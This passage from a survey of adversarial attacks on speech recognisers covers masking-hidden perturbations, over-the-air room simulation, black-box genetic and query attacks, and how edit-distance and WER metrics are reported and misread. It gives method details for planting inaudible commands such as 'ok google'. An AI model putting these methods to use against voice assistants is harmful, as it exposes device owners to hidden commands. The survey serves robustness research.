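The second stage lowered the mean distortion from −31 to −38 dB, which more than halves the perturbation's peak, but the result works reliably only against greedy decoding. A greedy decoder outputs the target if the target's token has a small lead in every frame, whereas beam search adds up the probabilities of alignments that give the same text. In the earlier two-frame example, the blank has a probability of 0.6 in both frames and "a" has 0.4. If the attacker's target is an empty transcript, the margin loss is already zero, yet "a" is the more probable text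 and a good beam search outputs it.

### Long targets, music and silence

Carlini and Wagner found that each extra character in the target required a perturbation about 0.1 dB louder, so a target 50 characters longer needs one about 5 dB louder, or 1.8 times the amplitude. Longer recordings were easier to attack, and the two effects seemed to roughly cancel out, though the data were too noisy to be sure. The attack could also make DeepSpeech write 50 characters per second, the maximum of one per frame, with a mean perturbation level of −18 dB.

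The attacker can also start from audio that isn't speech. With five-second clips of classical music, the attack took 20,000 steps, compared with at most 5,000 for speech, and the mean distortion was −20 dB.

Silence was the easiest target. A perturbation below −45 dB was enough to make DeepSpeech transcribe any phrase as nothing. The attacker accepts any mixture of blanks and spaces, so the loss for a frame is zero once either of them scores highest. Carlini and Wagner think this partly explains why long recordings are easier to attack. The attacker can silence the many sounds in a long recording that don't fit the target and keep the rest, but has to create new sounds in a short one.

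An empty transcript is a different kind of target for Whisper, because the attacker only has to make the decoder produce its end marker first, which stops it writing. *Whisper Smarter, not Harder* (2025) studies a short audio snippet that is trained to have this effect on most recordings. The attacker puts it before the speech, as GhostPrefix does with its sound. For the smaller Whisper models, an attacker can make the snippet less audible than in earlier work and keep most of its effect.

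### Progress before the first exact match

Carlini and Wagner count only an exact match as a success. That is a sensible final test for something like a voice command, but it does little to guide the search. A transcript with no correct words and one that is a letter away from the target both count as failures, so the attacker cannot tell whether the search is making progress.

In *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, Yakura and Sakuma (2018) especially needed a measure of partial progress because they tested their attack by playing it through a loudspeaker. They wanted DeepSpeech to transcribe four-second music clips as "hello world", "open the door" or "ok google". For each combination of clip and phrase, they saved 500 versions from different points in the search and played each one ten times, which took more than 18 hours. Besides the success rate, they recorded the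 average edit distance, in characters, between the transcription and the target phrase. This distance fell as the search went on and the perturbation grew louder, including while the success rate was still zero.

The edit distance also gives some idea of how far off the failures were. Two of their "ok google" clips each had an average distance of 0.6 over ten plays through the loudspeaker, or six edits in total. One clip succeeded eight times, so its two failures shared the six edits. The other succeeded nine times, but its only failure was six edits away from the nine-character phrase, so little of the phrase was left.

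Liu, Wan and colleagues (2020), in *Weighted-Sampling Audio Adversarial Example Attack*, used edit distance to find which stages of an attack take the most computing time. On DeepSpeech, reducing the distance from 3 to 2 took 7.5% of the total time, from 2 to 1 took 15.4%, and from 1 to 0 took 32.2%. The last three characters took more than half the time. This is because, as in the "ABCX" example, most of the audio no longer needs to change, but the loss still covers all of it.

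Their remedy compares the current transcript with the target, finds the stretch of audio behind each wrong character, and multiplies the perturbation there by 1.2. After the first exact match, the attack takes smaller and smaller steps. These and some other changes reduced the time for one example from about an hour to about four minutes, with a mean distortion of −47 dB. The attack also works against beam search. Carlini and Wagner had already reduced the time to a few minutes per example by computing ten at once, so the gain in speed is smaller than it looks.

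Yakura and Sakuma used the edit distance to monitor the search, and Liu and colleagues used it to decide where to strengthen the perturbation and when to reduce the step size. Neither group included it in the gradient.

### Are distant targets harder?

Jin, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, provide some data on whether a target that differs from the spoken words by only a few letters is easier to produce than an unrelated sentence. They took 100 recordings and made a target for each by randomly replacing, inserting or deleting words in its text, so the targets were at various edit distances from the original texts. They then attacked DeepSpeech 2 in two ways. One method changes the pitch and rhythm of the speech to match another recording and then adds an ordinary perturbation. The other searches for pitch and rhythm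 settings that produce the target, without adding a perturbation to the waveform. Both stop when the transcription matches the target, or after 3,000 steps.

Both methods did well at small edit distances. Beyond 6 edits, the pitch-and-rhythm search became less successful and slower. At 10 to 15 edits, it succeeded in 71.4% of cases and took 1,316 steps on average, compared with 85.7% and 795 steps for the ordinary perturbation. Above 20 edits, it did better than the ordinary perturbation.

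These percentages come from very few recordings. The figures 71.4% and 85.7% equal 5/7 and 6/7, so the difference may be a single recording, or two if there were 14. The results are weak evidence that distant targets are harder.

Most failed attacks came close to the target. Nearly half of the failed pitch-and-rhythm attacks ended one edit away from it, and no failure of either method ended more than 15 edits away. This also explains why the ranking of the two methods depends on the measure. The pitch-and-rhythm search does worse on success rate (82% against 85%) but better on WER to the target (4.3% against 7.2%, where lower is better).

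Carlini and Wagner's results suggest that edit distance is the wrong way to measure how hard it is to make a recogniser produce a chosen sentence. Silence was the easiest target, although edit distance would rank it among the hardest, because the distance from a sentence to an empty transcript is the sentence's full length. Lengthening the recording also made the attack easier, even though it normally increases the distance to a given target. Edit distance counts deletions and insertions equally, but removing a sound seems to be much easier for the attacker than creating one.

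Other experiments also suggest that the attack's success depends on how much text the attacker has to fit into the audio. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (2018), Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues varied the number of speech sounds in the target per second of audio. The WER measured against the target was lowest at about four sounds per second and clearly higher at faster rates. In *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019), Qin, Carlini and colleagues chose targets about as long as the original sentence because they considered it unrealistic to turn a 10-word clip into a 20-word one.

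### Hiding the perturbation under the speech

A limit on the peak level applies equally to all frequencies and moments, although the ear is more sensitive at some than at others. A loud sound makes quieter sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible. This effect is called masking, and MP3 compression uses it to discard sounds that listeners wouldn't hear. One can calculate a masking threshold for each moment and frequency from the original recording. Anything added below that threshold should be inaudible, even if it contains a lot of energy.

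Schönherr and colleagues attacked Kaldi, a widely used toolkit whose recognisers combine a neural network with an older kind of statistical model. The network gives probabilities for speech sounds in each frame, and a separate search turns these into words. The attack has three steps:

1. Find the timing of the target's sounds that best fits the existing audio. This is called forced alignment, and it settles at the start what Carlini and Wagner take from their first stage.
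2. Follow the gradient towards those sounds, back to the audio samples.
3. At each step, scale the gradient at every moment and frequency by how much room is left under the masking threshold, and set it to zero where there is none.

A parameter sets how many decibels the perturbation may exceed the threshold by. The table shows its effect on speech after 500 steps. The last column is the researchers' own measure of how audible the perturbation is.

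| Allowed excess | WER to the target | Audibility |
|---|---|---|
| no threshold | 2.1% | 10.1 dB |
| 40 dB | 11.1% | 6.5 dB |
| 20 dB | 36.4% | 5.5 dB |
| 10 dB | 92.7% | 4.7 dB |
| 0 dB | 138.2% | 3.1 dB |

In the strictest setting, the WER exceeds 100% because Kaldi often outputs the original words instead of the target, or in addition to it, and these can outnumber the target's words. Forced alignment greatly reduced the WER. Without it, dividing the audio evenly among the target's sounds gave a WER of 64.3% with an allowed excess of 20 dB.

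The strict settings do badly in this table partly because every attack ran for the same number of steps. In another test, Schönherr and colleagues allowed up to 5,000 steps, checked the transcript every 100 steps and stopped at the first exact match. They also avoided targets with too many sounds for the audio. At least 91 of 100 attacks then succeeded in every setting they tried, including an allowed excess of zero, and 98 succeeded in the best setting.

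Twenty-two listeners wrote down what they heard, to test whether people still understood the speech. Their WER was 12.59% on the original recordings and 12.61% on the attacked ones, and none of them picked up the hidden sentence. The words stayed intelligible, but this result does not show that the perturbation was inaudible. When listeners could compare the two versions directly, they usually rated the original higher.

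Qin and colleagues applied the idea to Lingvo, an encoder-decoder recogniser from Google. Instead of scaling the gradient, they added a penalty to the target's cross-entropy:

$$\ell_\theta = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \max\big(p_\delta(k) - \theta_x(k),\; 0\big)$$

Here $p_\delta(k)$ is the level of the perturbation in frequency band $k$, $\theta_x(k)$ is the masking threshold of the original recording in that band, and $K$ is the number of bands. Like the margin loss, the penalty is zero wherever the condition already holds, so it doesn't push the perturbation lower where it is already inaudible.

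Minimising both terms from the start did not work well, because a large perturbation is hard to push under the threshold. The attack therefore begins with a shrinking limit on the perturbation's sample values, much as Carlini and Wagner's does. Once it has a small perturbation that works, it drops the limit and adds the penalty. Every 20 steps, it raises the penalty's weight by a fifth if the recogniser writes the target, and every 50 steps it lowers the weight by a fifth if the recogniser does not. Here too, exact match controls the balance between the two terms but is not part of the gradient.

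All 1,000 attacks made Lingvo write the full target sentence, whereas it transcribed only 58.6% of the original recordings without error. In a listening test, listeners reported noise in 23% of their answers about the attacked clips, compared with 19% for clean clips and 66% for clips made with Carlini and Wagner's method. The difference between 23% and 19% was not statistically significant. However, when people compared an attacked clip with a clean one side by side, they picked the clean clip as more natural 66% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

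A perturbation hidden in this way can have more energy than an audible one, and therefore a worse SNR. *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)* ran both kinds of attack on Whisper in 2026. On a version trained with 32-bit numbers, moving the perturbation under the masking threshold lowered the SNR, averaged over short segments, from 26.4 to 23.9 dB.

Researchers still use listeners' transcripts as a check. The untargeted attack in *Beyond Waveform Robustness* resynthesises the speech instead of hiding a signal in it, and people's transcripts of the attacked audio had a WER of 5.47%.

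### Surviving a loudspeaker

All the successes so far depend on feeding the attacked file directly to the recogniser, and even slight changes to the file can make the attack fail. When Liu and colleagues added random noise to examples made with Carlini and Wagner's method, only 23% still gave the target at the lowest noise level they tried, and the WER was 49%. Perturbing only 5% of the audio samples made the examples more robust, and 71% still gave the target, with a WER of 4%.

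Carlini and Wagner could make a perturbation withstand a known disturbance by adding more distortion. It needed about 10 dB more to withstand random noise at −30 dB, and about 15 dB more to withstand MP3 compression. They could not make it work when played through the air.

A room changes a sound much more than faint noise does. The microphone picks up the direct sound and then many weaker, delayed copies from the walls and furniture. If $h(m)$ is the strength of the copy that arrives $m$ samples late, the microphone records

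$$x_h(n) = \sum_m h(m)\, x(n-m)$$

The list of values $h$ is the room's impulse response. It depends on the size of the room, its surfaces, and the positions of the loudspeaker and the microphone, so an attacker rarely knows it. The solution, borrowed from work on images and physical objects, is to minimise the average loss over many rooms:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{h}\big[L\big((x+\delta)_h,\, y^{*}\big)\big]$$

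The attack picks a new random room every step or every few steps. The method is like the search for a universal perturbation, but it averages over rooms instead of recordings.

Yakura and Sakuma used 615 measured impulse responses from public databases. They limited the perturbation to frequencies between 1,000 and 4,000 Hz, which ordinary loudspeakers and microphones reproduce, and added random noise during the search. For each of the six combinations of music clip and target phrase, they produced altered audio that DeepSpeech transcribed as the phrase in all ten plays, both from a loudspeaker half a metre away and over FM radio.

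These clips had SNRs between 0.2 and 13.4 dB. At 0.2 dB, the perturbation has almost as much energy as the music. Without the simulated rooms, the attack on "hello world" still worked, but only with a perturbation louder than the music (an SNR of about −4 dB). The paper's text describes the perturbations as quieter relative to the music for the Bach clip than for a pop song, but its tables show that they were relatively quieter for the pop song. The tables' result also fits the paper's explanation that the singing supplies some of the needed sounds.

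Between 32% and 56% of listeners noticed something abnormal in these clips, such as a bad phone line or birds in the background, but none heard the phrase. Even with a list of eight phrases to choose from, at most 8% picked the right one.

The researchers achieved the perfect success rate with phrases of only two or three words, and they chose each clip from 500 versions after playing them all in the room where they measured its success. Schönherr, Eisenhofer and colleagues (2019) object in *Imperio* that an attacker would need access to the room to do this.

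Qin and colleagues tried full sentences, but only in simulated rooms. They optimised over 1,000 rooms and tested 100 recordings in 100 others, with these results:

| Attack | Exact target | WER to the target |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner's, or masking alone | 0% | not reported |
| Optimised over rooms | 63% | 14.5% |
| Optimised over rooms, louder limit | 65% | 13.8% |
| Optimised over rooms, then masked | 50% | 23.0% |

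The rooms also raised Lingvo's WER on ordinary speech from 4.5% to 15.4%, so the recogniser wrote the attacker's sentence about as accurately as it transcribed ordinary speech under the same conditions. But the perturbations were now easy to hear. In the listening test, 83% of answers reported noise in the masked version, compared with 6% for clean audio. The researchers also say their examples do not fully work through a real loudspeaker.

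*Imperio* used a real loudspeaker, with full sentences and Kaldi as the recogniser. Schönherr and colleagues simulated box-shaped rooms of random size, up to 15 metres long and wide, and made 20 attacked recordings for each setting. They played each recording five times in a laboratory with an adjustable reverberation time (the time a sound takes to fade by 60 dB). They also varied how many samples of each simulated room's impulse response the attack took into account.

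| Reverberation time | 512 samples: WER | Exact | 8,192 samples: WER | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 s | 42.2% | 5 of 20 | 33.3% | 2 of 20 |
| 0.51 s | 68.9% | 1 of 20 | 42.0% | 2 of 20 |
| 0.65 s | 91.6% | 0 of 20 | 68.7% | 2 of 20 |

WER is measured against the target sentence, so lower is better for the attacker. In the first row, the longer simulation gives a lower average WER, but fewer recordings are transcribed exactly as the target (two rather than five). With only 20 recordings per setting, that difference could be chance. The longer simulation also required a louder perturbation: the average SNR over short segments fell from 7.6 to 3.2 dB.

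An attacker who wants one command to work can prepare many recordings in advance and play the best one, so the number of exact matches matters more than the average WER. Schönherr and colleagues use this argument to count their attack as successful despite the high WERs. The argument is reasonable as long as the attacker can tell which recording will work in the victim's room.

In the same experiments, keeping the perturbation near the masking threshold raised the WER in the first row from 33.3% to 69.6% for the longer simulation, though two recordings still gave the exact target. Tailoring the simulation to the laboratory made the attack on speech less successful, with a WER of 65.0% compared with 42.2% for random rooms. The attack sometimes worked without a direct path for the sound. With the loudspeaker outside an office and the door open, the WER was 82.7%, but one recording in 20 still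 gave the exact target.

### Chosen sentences on newer recognisers

The basic method still works on models much newer than DeepSpeech. *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)* applied Carlini and Wagner's attack to 12 English recognisers of four types, including Whisper and a CTC model built on wav2vec 2.0. Each attack had a different random target and ran for 4,000 steps. On ten of the recognisers, all 100 attacked recordings were transcribed as exactly the target sentence. The WER measured against the target was 0.4% on the eleventh and 10.4% on the twelfth, a version of Whisper.

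These perturbations are fragile in an unexpected way. Recognisers can run their calculations in different number formats, such as 32-bit or 16-bit, and for ordinary speech the choice makes almost no difference to most of them. For attacked recordings, it often does:

| Recogniser | Format in the attack | Format in the test | Sentences that miss the target | WER to the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
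| CTC | 32-bit | 16-bit (BF16) | 83% | 25.7% |
| Whisper | 32-bit | 16-bit (FP16) | 72% | 79.5% |

The CTC attack suffers more from the change when judged by exact match, but the Whisper attack suffers more when judged by WER. If the sentences are of similar length, those that miss the target on the CTC model have a WER of about 31%, so most of the attacker's words are still there. On Whisper, the figure is about 110%, which means that almost nothing of the target is left. A likely reason is that Whisper's decoder builds on its own earlier tokens, so one wrong token can lead the rest of the sentence away from the target, while a CTC model decides each frame separately.

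Choosing the format at random therefore takes little computation, but it only works as a defence against attackers who don't expect it. When the researchers averaged the loss over all the formats, as others had averaged it over rooms, every attack succeeded again. On German CTC models, these attacks had an average segment SNR of 17 to 19 dB. Adding a second defence, based on the recogniser's uncertainty, lowered the attacks' SNR to between −0.5 and 3.6 dB in the strongest version. At that level, the perturbation is about as strong as the speech and anyone would hear it.

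*Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025) attacks systems that translate speech into another language, and targets a chosen meaning instead of a fixed string of words. Its scenarios include altering a given recording, creating a sound that doesn't depend on a particular recording, and playing the attack over the air. Many sentences can express the same meaning, so a translation can be many edits away from the attacker's wording and still convey what the attacker intended.

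## How is edit distance used when the attacker sees only the transcript?

The attacks in the last two sections follow gradients, and edit distance has no useful ones. An attacker who can only send audio to a recogniser and read the transcript has no gradients anyway, so they can use edit distance directly. They alter the recording at random, count the edits between each new transcript and the target, and keep the versions with the fewest. In an untargeted attack, they keep the versions whose transcripts are furthest from the correct text.

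### A score with few values

Edit distance takes only whole numbers, so many candidates tie. In *SMACK*, Yu, Chang and colleagues (2023) point out that "back" and "ok" are both two edits from "book", although "back" sounds much more like "book". "Boat" is also two edits away. The table below compares the three transcripts with the target "book", with "ok" pronounced "okay" in the last column.

| Transcript | Word edits | Character edits | Edits in speech sounds |
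|---|---|---|---|
| back | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| boat | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| ok | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Whether the attacker counts words or characters, the score gives no reason to prefer one of these recordings to another.

Like the WER, the edit distance doesn't reflect progress toward the target until the transcript changes. If the probability of "book" rises from 0.01 to 0.45 while that of "back" falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the training loss of the target drops from 4.6 to 0.8, but the edit distance is still 2. Prescott and colleagues' control test showed that faint random noise hardly changes a transcript, so at the start of an attack nearly all the altered copies get the same score as the original recording.

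### Edit distance and acoustic closeness together

Khare, Aralikatte and Mani (2018), in *Adversarial Black-Box Attacks on Automatic Speech Recognition Systems using Multi-Objective Evolutionary Optimization*, added a second score that varies continuously. They attacked DeepSpeech and Kaldi on 100 clips from Common Voice, as follows:

1. Make 100 copies of the clip, each with random noise on its samples.
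2. Give each copy two scores. One is its acoustic distance from the original, computed from a compact description of the spectrum in 25-millisecond windows. The other is the edit distance between its transcript and the recogniser's transcript of the clean clip or, in a targeted attack, the target.
3. Pair the copies and blend each pair into three new ones, in the proportions 1:1, 2:1 and 1:2.
4. Add fresh noise to each sample with a probability of 0.5%, which affects about 160 of the 32,000 samples in a two-second clip.
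5. Rank the old and new copies together, keep the best 30 and return to step 2. Stop after 50 rounds, called generations, or when the best set no longer changes.

The ranking in step 5 uses Pareto dominance, so the attacker doesn't have to choose how to weight noise against edits. One copy dominates another if it is at least as good on both scores and better on one. For example, an untargeted attack might produce three copies: A has an acoustic distance of 2 and causes one edit, B has a distance of 3 and causes three edits, and C has a distance of 4 and causes three edits. B dominates C, but neither A nor B dominates the other, so the search keeps both.

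When copies have the same edit distance, this ranking favours the one closest to the original. That tie-break selects quieter audio rather than audio closer to producing a new error, so the attacker still can't detect progress until the transcript changes.

### What the "WER" of 5.4 counts

The abstract reports that the attack increased the WER by up to 980%, based on the mean "WERs" for the untargeted attacks with two versions of the algorithm. NSGA-II, a standard method, also favours copies that differ from the rest, to keep the population varied.

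| Recogniser | Clean clips | Simple genetic algorithm | NSGA-II |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeech | 0.5 | 5.4 | 3.7 |
| Kaldi | 1.0 | 3.9 | 4.68 |

The 980% is the increase from 0.5 to 5.4 (4.9/0.5 = 9.8). If 5.4 were a rate, the WER would be 540%, nearly three times the 193% that a white-box attack achieved on HuBERT, and Kaldi would have had a WER of 100% on clean speech.

The figures make sense as average numbers of word edits per clip. Khare and colleagues describe the results of their targeted attacks as a number of "words away" from the target. They also put the "WER" between an original text of $n$ words and its target at $n$ to $n+1$, or about 5 to 6, which is possible for a count but not for a rate. Their printed examples fit this reading. "The one you are blocking" became "the money of locking", which is four word edits and a WER of 80%, and "Never mind about that" became "no i about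 that", which is two edits and a WER of 50%.

At about five words per clip, the attack raised the WER from roughly 10% to 108% on DeepSpeech and from 20% to 94% on Kaldi, which is severe but not extraordinary. The 980% is correct as a relative increase, because dividing both edit counts by the same number of words doesn't change their ratio, but it depends heavily on the clean score. Kaldi's increase was only 368%, mainly because Kaldi made twice as many errors as DeepSpeech on clean speech. In absolute terms, the attack added 4.9 edits per clip on DeepSpeech and 3.7 on Kaldi.

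Reading the counts as rates distorts comparisons with other papers, especially for the targeted attacks. The paper's table gives 1.5 and 2.14 for DeepSpeech and 3.33 for Kaldi. (The text gives 1.0 and 1.83 instead, without explaining the difference.) If these were rates, the table's figures would be 150% to 333%, worse than an empty transcript. But they are counts, and the targets had between two and about six words. If the average was four, the WER to the target was a moderate 40% to 80% or so, and the transcript usually contained some of the target. Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information*, dismiss the attack as ineffective because of its "relatively large" WER. They may have mistaken the counts for rates. Their conclusion still holds for an attacker who needs an exact command, but not for one who would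 accept part of it.

The listening test has a similar problem. Twenty-seven people each received 24 clips to transcribe and rate, which would make 648 answers, but the analysis uses 225. Their transcripts of attacked clips differed from the original text by 1.5 word edits on average, and Khare and colleagues conclude that listeners noticed no significant difference. For five-word clips, 1.5 edits is a WER of about 30%, three times DeepSpeech's rate on the clean versions. Without human transcripts of the clean clips, we can't tell how many of these errors the attack caused. The other answers are better evidence that the perturbations were faint. More than 80% of the participants needed little or no effort to understand the clips, and people told original and attacked clips apart only half the time, no better than guessing, although 27% heard ticks in the background.

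### Edit distance as a switch

Taori and colleagues' genetic attack on DeepSpeech used the target's CTC loss as its score. This loss changes even when the transcript does not, but computing it requires the network's output probabilities, so Khare and colleagues call the attack "grey-box" at best.

Edit distance had a smaller role: it determined when the attack changed methods. The genetic algorithm ran until the transcript was within two character edits of the target. After that, only a few places in the audio still needed to change, and adding random noise everywhere was more likely to do harm, so the attack estimated the gradient instead. It changed one sample at a time and measured how the CTC loss responded. Doing this for every sample of a five-second clip would take 80,000 queries per step, so the attack tested 100 random samples per step.

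The paper also uses edit distance to report its result. It gives an average similarity to the target of 89.25%, but it divides the edit distance by the length of the original transcript, not of the target. With a mean distance of 2.3 characters, that similarity implies original transcripts of about 21 characters. The target, two common English words and a space, is perhaps 11 characters long. Dividing by the target's length would therefore give a CER of about 20%, roughly twice the 10.75% implied by the reported similarity.

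### Services that return only text

Some commercial services, including Alibaba's and iFlytek's, return no probabilities, so the CTC loss is out of reach. Zheng and colleagues attacked such services without using edit distance at all. They start from synthetic speech of the target command, which the service already transcribes correctly, and move it towards an innocent recording $x$. With $C(x')$ for the transcript of a candidate $x'$ and $y^{*}$ for the target, they minimise

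$$\mathcal{L}(x') = \begin{cases} D(x', x) & \text{if } C(x') = y^{*} \\ +\infty & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $D$ is the distance between the two recordings. Candidates that produce the target now have a continuous score, so they rarely tie. A candidate that misses by one letter counts for nothing, which does little harm because the search never has to find its way to the target. To cope with the huge number of samples, the attack divides them into groups and improves one group at a time.

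A high success rate means little here because the search starts from an example that already succeeds. This attack and five other methods that use only the final text all produced ten out of ten commands on each of five services. This attack did so with less noise, at an average SNR of 14.4 dB, compared with between 6.2 and 8.5 dB for the other five.

A service can also return no text. In *PhantomSound*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2023) mixed the commands "stop" and "backward" into one recording, and Google's service returned no transcript. An image classifier given a mixture of a cat and a dog still chose a label. Empty transcripts are all the same edit distance from the target text, so a search that uses edit distance can't rank the recordings that produced them. *PhantomSound* therefore adds short speech sounds to the command, because the service rejects these less often than noise or a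 whole second command.

Yu and colleagues kept edit distance but added measures of pronunciation. For a transcript $t'$ and a target $t$, their score is

$$w_1 \frac{\mathrm{Lev}(t', t)}{|t'| + |t|} + w_2\, D(t', t) - w_3\, S(t', t)$$

plus a term for speech quality. $\mathrm{Lev}$ is the edit distance in characters, and the $w$'s are weights. $D$ measures how different the speech sounds are, with a larger penalty for confusing a vowel with a consonant. $S$ is higher for pairs of sounds that often replace each other in alternative pronunciations of the same word. Dividing by the lengths already separates "ok" (2/6, or 0.33) from "back" and "boat" (both 2/8, or 0.25) in the earlier example, and the terms for pronunciation can separate "back" from "boat". The edit distance remains in the formula because a transcript can sound almost like the target and still be the wrong text.

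This attack uses a speech synthesiser to change the pitch, rhythm and loudness of the speech instead of adding noise. Across five recognisers, three of them commercial, it produced the exact target in 84.9% of cases, with a WER of 11.4% against the target. It succeeded more often when the target was few edits from the original sentence, which agrees with the weak evidence from DeepSpeech 2 in the previous section. However, it also helped if the target and the original shared speech sounds.

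The most recent attack of this kind returns to Khare and colleagues' design. In *Generative Testing of Automated Speech Recognition Systems*, Wilbrand Peña, Weißl and Stocco (2026) attacked the smallest Whisper model using Pareto ranking on two objectives, an automatic estimate of audio quality and the share of the original's content words that remain in the transcript. The second is even coarser than edit distance, since a sentence with four content words has only five possible scores. The attack nevertheless changed the transcript in 98% of cases. In one, "a grand season for hikes" became "a grand Caesar for Heiks".

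A coarse score was enough here, probably because the search adjusted only one number for each speech sound in a synthesised sentence. The researchers also ran the search with the same scores on the waveform, by mixing in random noise. Listeners rated the sound quality of those clips 1.24 out of 5, compared with 4.81 for the synthesised ones. What the attacker can change seems to matter more than how finely the score is divided. The original recordings were also synthetic, so the result is weak evidence about altering a recording of a real person.

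The attacks compare as follows.

| Attack | Score | Queries per recording |
|---|---|---|
| Taori and colleagues | CTC loss of the target (needs probabilities) | about 300,000, or 9,620 in a rerun |
| Khare and colleagues | edit distance and acoustic distance | not reported |
| Zheng and colleagues | acoustic distance, if the text matches exactly | 30,000 (10,000 on Google) |
| Guo and colleagues | how close the audio is to the point where the text changes | about 300 untargeted, 1,500 targeted |
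| Yu and colleagues | edit distance, pronunciation and speech quality | 1,157 |
| Wilbrand Peña and colleagues | remaining content words and audio quality | 5,067 |

These query counts are only a rough guide to efficiency. Both Zheng and colleagues and Yu and colleagues give a figure for Taori and colleagues' attack, and the two differ by a factor of about 30. Yu and colleagues think their attack needs fewer queries because of the pronunciation terms, but it also has far fewer values to adjust than an attack on individual samples.

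Queries cost money, and sending many similar ones in a short time can alert the service. *ALIF* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) cites a cost of about $1,200 for 300,000 queries to Google's service. At that price, 30,000 queries cost $120 and 1,157 cost less than $5. The attack in *ALIF* needs only 35 queries on average, but it hides a command in audio that sounds like gibberish to people, instead of changing the transcript of intelligible speech.

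### Estimating a gradient from transcripts

Aravindhan, Govindarajulu and Shah (2025), in *Decoding Deception*, tried to recover a gradient from Whisper's transcripts alone. Their method is zeroth-order optimisation, which estimates the slope of a score $s$ by changing one input value slightly in both directions:

$$\hat{g}_i = \frac{s(x + h e_i) - s(x - h e_i)}{2h}$$

$e_i$ selects the value to change, and $h$ is the size of the change. The score $s$ compares the directions of two vectors that represent the meanings of the transcript and the correct text. This score is continuous, but it still depends only on the transcript. If neither small change alters the transcript, the estimate is exactly zero, as it would be with edit distance.

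Edit distance determines when the attack stops, because an attack counts as successful once the WER reaches 50%. All the attacks succeeded, at SNRs of 1.5 to 4 dB. In one example at 4 dB, "He knows them both" became "He lives in the gulf", a WER of 100%. At these SNRs, the perturbation has 40% to 71% of the energy of the speech, so anyone would hear it, and the success rate means little when so much noise is allowed.

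Ordinary noise of that strength might do much of the same damage, but the paper didn't test random noise at the same SNR. The closest figures come from *ASR Under Noise* (2025), which mixed background sounds into Javanese speech. A small Whisper model fine-tuned on Javanese had a WER of 60.4% on clean recordings, and 77.6% and 133.5% in two noisy conditions. The noise added 17 points in one condition and 73 in the other, while the attack added about 45 if Whisper's clean WER was near 5%. The comparison is loose because the language and the kind of noise differ. Whisper is probably more robust to noise in English, and Radford and colleagues found that it handled pub noise at SNRs below 10 dB better than the other models they tested. Even so, the loudness of the perturbation could account for much of the 50%.

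The SNRs reported for the paper's white-box attacks are too unreliable for a useful comparison. Two tables list an attack on DeepSpeech with the same limit and the same CER of 51.35%, but one gives the SNR as 21.6 dB and the other as 6.0 dB. Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues' attack on WavLM, which added 83 points with a much quieter perturbation (10 dB), gives a better idea of how much gradients help.

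## When does a wrong transcript count as a successful attack?

Aravindhan and colleagues counted an attack as successful once the WER reached 50%. A threshold of 10% would have let them use fainter noise, and a higher one would probably have turned some of their successes into failures. Any reported result depends on the success threshold, the reference text, how results are averaged over recordings, and how loud the perturbation is allowed to be.

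### The true text or the clean transcript

Papers on untargeted attacks measure transcription errors against two different references. One is the true text, written down by a person. The other is the clean transcript, which is the recogniser's output for the same recording before the attack.

Suppose a speaker says "turn off the kitchen light", the recogniser transcribes the clean audio as "turn of the kitchen light", and an attack changes the transcript to "turn on the kitchen light". The WER against the true text is 20% both before and after the attack, so the attack seems to have done nothing, but the WER against the clean transcript rises from 0% to 20%.

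The two scores can only differ by so much, because edit distance obeys the triangle inequality: turning one text into another never takes more edits than going through a third text on the way. With $r$ for the true text, $c$ for the clean transcript and $a$ for the transcript under attack,

$$|\,d(r,a) - d(c,a)\,| \le d(r,c)$$

The right-hand side is the number of errors the recogniser makes without an attack. Xie and colleagues measured a clean WER of about 2% for a large wav2vec 2.0 model on LibriSpeech, so the choice of reference hardly matters there. On Common Voice, which has more varied speakers and microphones, the same model's clean WER was 26%, so the choice could change a result by roughly 26 percentage points.

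Researchers can measure errors against the system's transcript of the clean audio, which needs no human transcriber and shows only what the attack changed, or against the true text, which shows how useful the attacked transcript still is.

### A threshold of half the characters

In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems*, Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2019) wanted to find one perturbation that would make DeepSpeech badly mistranscribe any recording. They agreed with Carlini and Wagner that an error like "sentense" for "sentence" is no use to an attacker, so they counted an attack as successful only if the character error rate (CER) against the clean transcript exceeded 0.5.

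The same threshold controls the search for the perturbation $v$:

1. Start with $v = 0$.
2. Add $v$ to the next training recording $x$ and compute the CER between the new transcript and the clean one. If it is already above 0.5, go on to the next recording.
3. Otherwise, look for a small extra signal $r$ that pushes the CER above 0.5. Take repeated gradient-sign steps and stop as soon as the CER passes the threshold.
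4. Add $r$ to $v$ and clip every sample to the permitted range.
5. Go through the training recordings again until the success rate on a separate set of recordings is high enough.

The CER decides which recordings need work and when to stop, but it has no useful gradient. The steps in the third stage therefore minimise

$$J(r) = c\,\|r\|_2^2 - L_{\mathrm{CTC}}(x+v+r,\; C(x))$$

where $C(x)$ is the clean transcript and $c$ is a weight that keeps the extra signal small. Lowering $J$ raises the CTC loss of the clean transcript.

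(The printed algorithm has the two transcripts in the opposite order from the definition of the CER, which would mean dividing by the length of the new transcript. This is probably a slip, but it could change the outcome. If 12 edits turn a 20-character transcript into one of 30 characters, the CER is 60% by the definition and 40% in the swapped order.)

Neekhara and colleagues trained a perturbation of about nine seconds on 5,000 recordings from Common Voice, and cut it to the length of each recording. They also tested it on a recogniser built on WaveNet, which they had not used to find the perturbation. The table shows the results on recordings they had not used for training. The limit is in 16-bit units, and the level is the perturbation's peak relative to the speech's peak.

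| Limit | Mean level | DeepSpeech, success | DeepSpeech, mean CER | WaveNet, success | WaveNet, mean CER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | −38.3 dB | 72.5% | 82% | 27.0% | 37% |
| 200 | −35.8 dB | 80.5% | 95% | 31.2% | 40% |
| 300 | −32.3 dB | 89.06% | 111% | 42.1% | 47% |
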